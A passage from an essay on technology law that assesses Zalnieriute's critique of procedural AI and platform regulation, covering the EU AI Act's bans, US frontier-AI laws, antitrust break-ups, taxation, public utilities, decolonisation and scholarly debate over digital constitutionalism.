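| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Same |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to unjustified treatment or treatment in an unrelated context |
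| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases | No listed exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data allowed |
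| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public | Allowed for certain missing people and victims, serious threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

In 2026 EU lawmakers also backed a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

These are substantive limits, and companies that break them risk fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. But the police exception is large. A city could still use live facial recognition in its stations for the permitted purposes if national law allowed it and a court or independent authority approved. The Act also treats searches of recorded footage as high-risk without banning them outright. It exempts national security altogether, so it would not forbid the kind of interception at issue in *Big Brother Watch*.

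Zalnieriute contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, which, she writes, "did not proclaim that certain areas should not be automated" or that companies should never process some data. This claim is too strong, because Article 9 of the GDPR starts by prohibiting the processing of sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in principle.

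Both articles have broad exceptions, including explicit consent, so she is right that neither completely bans the use of a type of data or a type of decision. But regulators can still enforce Article 9. In 2024 the Dutch regulator relied partly on it when it fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of scraped faces. The AI Act's ban on such scraping is simpler and stricter, but it builds on a limit already in the GDPR.

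### American bans and the new frontier AI laws

Zalnieriute's other "first seeds" are American moratoriums on facial recognition, and she names Oregon and New York City. Neither is a good example. Oregon restricts facial recognition on police body cameras, but the broad ban she seems to have in mind is the city of Portland's. New York City requires shops to post notices when they collect biometric data and forbids them to sell it, but its police still use facial recognition. New York State, not the city, imposed a moratorium, and later a ban, on the technology in schools.

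San Francisco would have been a better example for her argument, since it banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Even there, *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police had asked other agencies to run searches for them. A record of outside requests that inspectors could check would make this easier to detect.

The newest American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, rely much more on procedure. Zalnieriute's 2023 texts predate these laws, so applying her argument to them extends it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer must follow its own framework, but the law largely lets the developer decide how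 much risk is acceptable.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could be an improvement if auditors can examine a company's systems and test its claims. If auditors mostly read documents the company gives them, the audits will repeat the weakness of the Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments.

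New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could have disputed at length what "unreasonable" meant, but the ban was a substantive limit, and the amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

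## What the new digital constitution would contain

Zalnieriute has not drafted a constitutional text. The "new digital constitution" she calls for in the abstract of *Against Procedural Fetishism* is a list of reforms that different lawmakers would pursue at the same time. In the Cambridge chapter she concedes that these "might not achieve substantive policy change alone", but she expects them to reinforce one another. Besides prohibitions like those in the AI Act, she proposes the following:

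| Reform | Power it targets | Legal instrument | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data treaty | Companies' use of personal data across borders | A treaty that binds companies directly | Its exact terms, and who would enforce it |
| End of safe harbours | Companies' protection from liability | Repeal or revision of existing laws | What would replace them |
| Break-ups | Control of markets | Competition law | What would happen to each company's data |
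| Taxation | Concentrated wealth | A minimum corporate tax, as a start | Any further tax, and who would receive the money |
| Public utilities | Private control of search and social media | Strict regulation or public ownership | Which of the two, and who would pay |
| Decolonisation | The hold of rich countries and their companies over poorer ones | Laws that recognise extraction and exploitation | The duties those laws would impose |

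### A treaty that binds companies

Zalnieriute wants limits on when companies may collect, use and exchange personal data, and a ban on "manipulative technologies and biometrics". Biometrics identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily features, so a literal ban would stop people from unlocking their phones with a fingerprint. She presumably means something narrower, but she leaves the treaty's "exact parameters" for later. Instead, she rebuts an argument she attributes to technology companies, that international law cannot impose duties directly on private firms.

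Zalnieriute rebuts this with a historical example. In 1603 Dutch sailors captured the *Santa Catarina*, a Portuguese merchant ship, near Singapore. Hugo Grotius, whom many lawyers regard as the father of modern international law, defended the seizure as counsel to the Dutch East India Company. He argued that the law of nations "places public bodies and private companies in the same category", and that a trading company could therefore wage war as a state could. Zalnieriute calls such companies the Googles and Facebooks of their time. She reasons that if international law could accommodate them, it can impose obligations on today's technology companies.

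This disproves the claim that international law has only ever dealt with states. But Grotius was arguing for his client's right to keep a captured ship, not for a duty that anyone could enforce against the company. Companies can have rights under international law without enforceable duties. Modern investment treaties, for example, let companies take governments to international tribunals, but the people a company harms usually cannot take it to one.

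Grotius is also an awkward ally for someone who wants to decolonise the law. In *Global constitutionalism in the early modern period*, van Ittersum argues that his understanding of natural law cannot be separated from his justification of Dutch empire-building. Van Ittersum also criticises a "fetishism of treaties", the lazy assumption that treaties are ironclad guarantees of Indigenous peoples' rights. A data treaty could likewise fail to protect rights if nobody enforced it.

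A 1969 treaty on oil pollution would have been a better precedent for Zalnieriute. It makes the owner of a tanker, usually a company, liable for spills, and victims can sue in national courts. A treaty can therefore impose enforceable duties on companies, at least when the duty is narrow, the harm is measurable and states let victims sue in their courts. Misuse of personal data is harder to measure than an oil spill, but a ban on a specific practice might work the same way.

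The United Nations has been trying to write a treaty on business and human rights since 2014, when the Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. At the eleventh round, in October 2025, governments were still arguing over the text. Recent drafts would require states to regulate companies and make companies liable under national law, but would not bind companies directly. Even if adopted, such a treaty would therefore fall short of what Zalnieriute wants. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is weaker still on this point, because it lets each state choose how to deal with private companies.

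A less ambitious data treaty might be quicker to negotiate. IT for Change's *A New Convention for Data and Cyberspace* proposes one that would apply offline principles to the internet, and argues that negotiations need not take long because countries already accept those principles. Zalnieriute's constitution lacks this advantage because many governments do not accept the bans she proposes.

She would also abolish or reconsider laws that shield companies from liability. One of her examples is the EU–US data transfer framework, which lets American companies receive Europeans' data once they certify that they follow a set of privacy principles. This is a fair example of a procedure that allows a practice. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025.

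Her other example is Section 230, the American law that generally prevents people from suing websites over what users post. She calls it a regime of "procedural avoidance of liability", but a website does not have to follow any procedure to be protected. American copyright law, which protects platforms that remove material after a complaint, fits her description much better.

### Breaking up and taxing the companies

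Zalnieriute borrows her plans for break-ups from other scholars. Facebook would have to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Amazon would become four separate businesses, covering online retail, physical shops, web services and advertising. Regulators could also confine a company to its own sector, which would probably have stopped Amazon from buying the supermarket chain Whole Foods. The Sherman Act of 1890, the American law against monopolies, already provides the main legal tool. She acknowledges that sceptics doubt break-ups would make people better off in the long run, but her reply that "we must start somewhere" does not really answer them.

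American courts have so far been reluctant to start there:

- **Google's search engine:** A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.
- **Google's advertising technology:** Another judge found illegal monopolies in April 2025. The Justice Department then asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange.
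- **Meta:** In November 2025 a judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had not proved that Facebook's parent company still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. Meta could therefore keep Instagram and WhatsApp. The Commission appealed in January 2026.
- **Amazon:** The Commission sued in 2023, and the court set the trial for February 2027.

Congress has not done much either. Of the five bipartisan bills Zalnieriute mentions, only the one on merger filing fees became law. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which could have forced the kind of split she proposes for Amazon, did not pass.

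It is also unclear how much break-ups would reduce surveillance. If Instagram became independent but still relied on targeted advertising, it would have the same reasons to collect data, and perhaps a stronger one, since it would have to compete with Facebook. The remedy in the Google search case has a related problem, because sharing search data helps competitors but also gives more companies information about people's searches, although the court required privacy protections.

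The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closer to joining the two aims. It bars the largest platforms from combining people's data across services without consent, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving users a proper choice. This limit is substantive, but a company can lift it by getting people to agree.

On taxation, Zalnieriute points to the 2021 agreement by 136 countries and jurisdictions on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. She expected it to take effect in 2023, but the EU and several other places began applying it in 2024. If a multinational pays less than 15% in one country, the agreement lets other countries collect the difference. In January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main rules that allow this. Google, Meta and Amazon still have to pay the minimum taxes that many countries charge on profits booked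 within their borders, but the exemption greatly weakens the agreement for the companies she has in mind.

Even without the exemption, the tax would have served her purposes poorly, because its revenue goes mainly to countries where companies have their headquarters or book their profits, and seldom to those that supply the minerals, labour or data. Taxes on digital sales would send more of the money to the countries where users live, but the United States strongly opposes them. Canada dropped its digital sales tax in June 2025 to rescue trade talks with Washington.

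### Public utilities and the state

Zalnieriute does not want competition law to crowd out "more radical solutions". Of these, she most emphasizes turning search engines, social networks and AI platforms into public utilities. She mentions two ways to do this without choosing between them. A regulated utility, such as an electricity company, remains privately owned, but a public authority controls its prices and conduct. Under public ownership, a city or national government runs the service itself.

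This plan can be combined with break-ups, even though utility regulation usually accepts a monopoly and tries to control it. The telephone company AT&T was a regulated monopoly until a settlement with the government split it up in 1984, and its former local businesses remained regulated afterwards. Amazon's web services could similarly become a separate company and then a regulated utility.

Either arrangement would let lawmakers forbid targeted advertising. Zalnieriute wants to "rethink" its role as the foundation of the internet, but she does not say whether taxpayers or users would then have to pay for the service. There is little sign of any of this happening in the United States. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators could not apply even a light form of utility regulation to internet providers.

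The bigger difficulty with public ownership is the power it would give the state. The Australian government ran the Robodebt debt scheme using tax records, with no shareholders involved. A government that owned the main search engine would have far more revealing records. Russia is a cautionary example, since companies linked to state-controlled Gazprom took over VK, the country's largest social network, in 2021.

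A private owner can at least refuse government demands, as Telegram did in Russia. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined the US military's request for unrestricted access to its tools, citing worries about domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Verfassungsblog's *Private Power, Public Values* (2026) presents this as a reason to recognise digital companies as potential drivers of constitutional rights. This usefully corrects Zalnieriute's picture of companies and states mostly helping each other. But such refusals depend on managers who may change their minds, and a regulated utility might find it harder to defy the government that controls its prices.

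Historical examples do not settle who the owner should be. *Reining in Big Tech Corporations* (2026) lists state control of the English East India Company among past restraints on corporations, alongside the AT&T break-up and the first American antitrust laws. Britain did eventually bring the company under control, and in 1858 it took over the company's territories. It then ruled India itself for another 89 years, and Indians had no more say in who governed them than before.

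A digital utility would need limits on the state as well as on the company. A law could forbid the police and intelligence services to search its records in bulk, and engineers could encrypt messages so that the operator has nothing readable to hand over. Zalnieriute's opposition to mass surveillance suggests that she would support these limits, but her utility proposal does not include them.

### Decolonisation

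Zalnieriute uses "decolonisation" to mean changing who bears the burdens of AI and who writes its rules. Those burdens begin with the mining of materials such as cobalt for batteries, which comes mostly from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where miners often work in dangerous conditions. People in poorer countries also do much of the data labelling and content moderation. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

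She wants new laws to recognise this exploitation, though recognition alone would not raise wages. A ban on importing minerals from mines that use forced labour, or a minimum rate of pay for data work, would be the kind of substantive limit her argument calls for. The EU has mostly taken a procedural approach. Its 2024 directive on corporate due diligence requires very large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and address them. Lawmakers have since narrowed it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and postponed it until 2029.

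Zalnieriute criticizes the rule-making of both the United States and the EU. The United States used trade agreements to promote the free flow of information, which lets American companies collect data around the world, while securing strict protection for those companies' intellectual property. The EU exports its own ideas of data protection and "ethical" AI, which other countries have to adopt or work around. The American position shifted a little in 2023, when the United States withdrew its support for free-flow rules in talks at the World Trade Organization.

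Her data treaty could repeat the problem. If European lawyers modeled it on the GDPR, poorer countries would again receive rules that others had written. They would need real influence over the text, and she does not explain how they would get it.

She also wants lawmakers to draw on Indigenous knowledge, but her main example, a project called Technologies for Liberation, studies how surveillance harms Indigenous people and other marginalised groups, so it provides evidence of harm more than an alternative way of making law. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, better illustrates what an alternative could look like. It collected recordings of Māori speech to build language tools, and it licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. The community makes decisions about the data collectively instead of relying on individual consent, as European data protection law mostly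 does.

Finally, Zalnieriute wants places where people can develop such ideas away from the main powers. She points to the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, an alliance of civil society groups whose name recalls the countries that refused to take sides in the Cold War. It rejects both Silicon Valley's pursuit of profit and the Chinese Communist Party's pursuit of control, and wants communities to work out their own approaches. The movement cannot pass laws, so its ideas would become law only if governments adopted them.

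### The dispute over the constitutional frame

All of these reforms could be made without using the word "constitution". For example, competition authorities can break up companies, and parliaments can tax them. Scholars disagree about whether the word helps.

Angelo Golia, who co-edited the journal issue containing Zalnieriute's article, wants to keep digital constitutionalism but change the theory behind it. In *Critique of digital constitutionalism* (2024), he argues that the field relies too much on liberal constitutional theory, which was designed to restrain governments and protect individuals. On his account, the pursuit of money or information can also dominate people, sometimes without anyone intending it. User consent does not solve this problem, because the combined effect of a platform's data use could damage journalism or elections even if every user freely agreed to it.

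Golia therefore wants to change how companies work internally, and some of his proposals fill gaps in Zalnieriute's programme. She wants to tax technology companies, and he suggests basing the tax on their number of active users or the amount of data they process, whether or not they make a profit. She wants people to have a say in how the companies are run, and he would give representatives of workers, the press, public health and the environment a share in decisions. He would also press companies to negotiate agreements to share profits with the people whose online activity generates those profits.

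He accepts that the field has concentrated on procedure, and mentions the charge of "procedural fetishism", but he thinks many of the procedures are valuable. He sees Meta's Oversight Board as a possible way for outsiders to make demands, while Zalnieriute sees it as an attempt to prevent regulation. The shared decision-making he proposes is itself a procedure, and the representatives might vote to keep the surveillance. She could reasonably answer that some practices should not be put to a vote inside the company.

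Petros Terzis would drop the constitutional project altogether. Terzis (2024), in *Against digital constitutionalism*, makes three main objections:

- Digital constitutionalists treat users like citizens, although for the companies they are a source of data and labour. Citizens can fight over the terms of their constitution, but users can only accept or refuse the terms of service.
- They describe a sudden digital revolution and overlook the much longer history of corporate power.
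- They assume that companies grew powerful because law was absent, when law often helped them. The European Commission, for instance, approved Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick.

The last two objections do little to weaken Zalnieriute's argument. Her account goes back to the Dutch East India Company, and she blames trade rules and safe harbours for helping today's companies. She and Terzis also both complain about what is open to debate. He points out that people get to discuss how a social network should moderate posts, but not whether they want social networks that depend on advertising.

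Terzis's first objection is harder for Zalnieriute to answer, because she calls her programme a "new social contract". A contract suggests parties who can bargain, and her account of the companies' power suggests that users cannot. Terzis also fears that constitutional language will make the present distribution of power look settled and legitimate. That fear is reasonable for a charter that a platform writes for itself, but much less so for a law that breaks the platform up. In his article, he mostly asks lawyers to study how law and technology create corporate power, which is useful but leaves the question of what to enact for later.

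Two defences of the field appeared in 2025. Celeste's *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism* mainly responds to other critics, such as Costello, Pereira and Keller, who worry that constitutional language flatters private companies. Celeste replies that scholars use constitutionalism as a "lens" or "litmus test", and that they can call the Oversight Board a step towards constitutional government without approving of Meta, because the comparison also shows how far the company falls short.

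This defends the scholars' intentions well but does not answer Zalnieriute's objection, which is about the content of the test. If the test mostly measures transparency, appeals and outside review, a company can improve its score without giving up any practice she would forbid. Celeste's test also covers fundamental rights, so it does not have to be procedural, but much depends on which rights scholars apply and how strictly.

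Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, cites Zalnieriute briefly, in a footnote, as one of the critics who he says wrongly count ordinary American and European regulation as digital constitutionalism. He sees the long series of bills of rights for the internet as the core of the field, and more than two-thirds of those in one survey came from civil society groups. If he is right, she has blamed the field for laws it did not write. But he also credits the movement with helping to inspire European legislation, so even on his account the two are not entirely separate.

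Yilma describes digital constitutionalism as an unfinished "discourse" that works gradually, by persuasion. As evidence that it can work, he cites the GDPR, which became more protective after the Snowden revelations, though that change may owe more to the scandal than to any declaration. He concedes most of Zalnieriute's points about the field's softness, but he considers it normal for advocacy, while she considers it a failure. Her own call for a new digital constitution binds nobody and urges lawmakers to act, so by his definition it belongs to the discourse she criticises.
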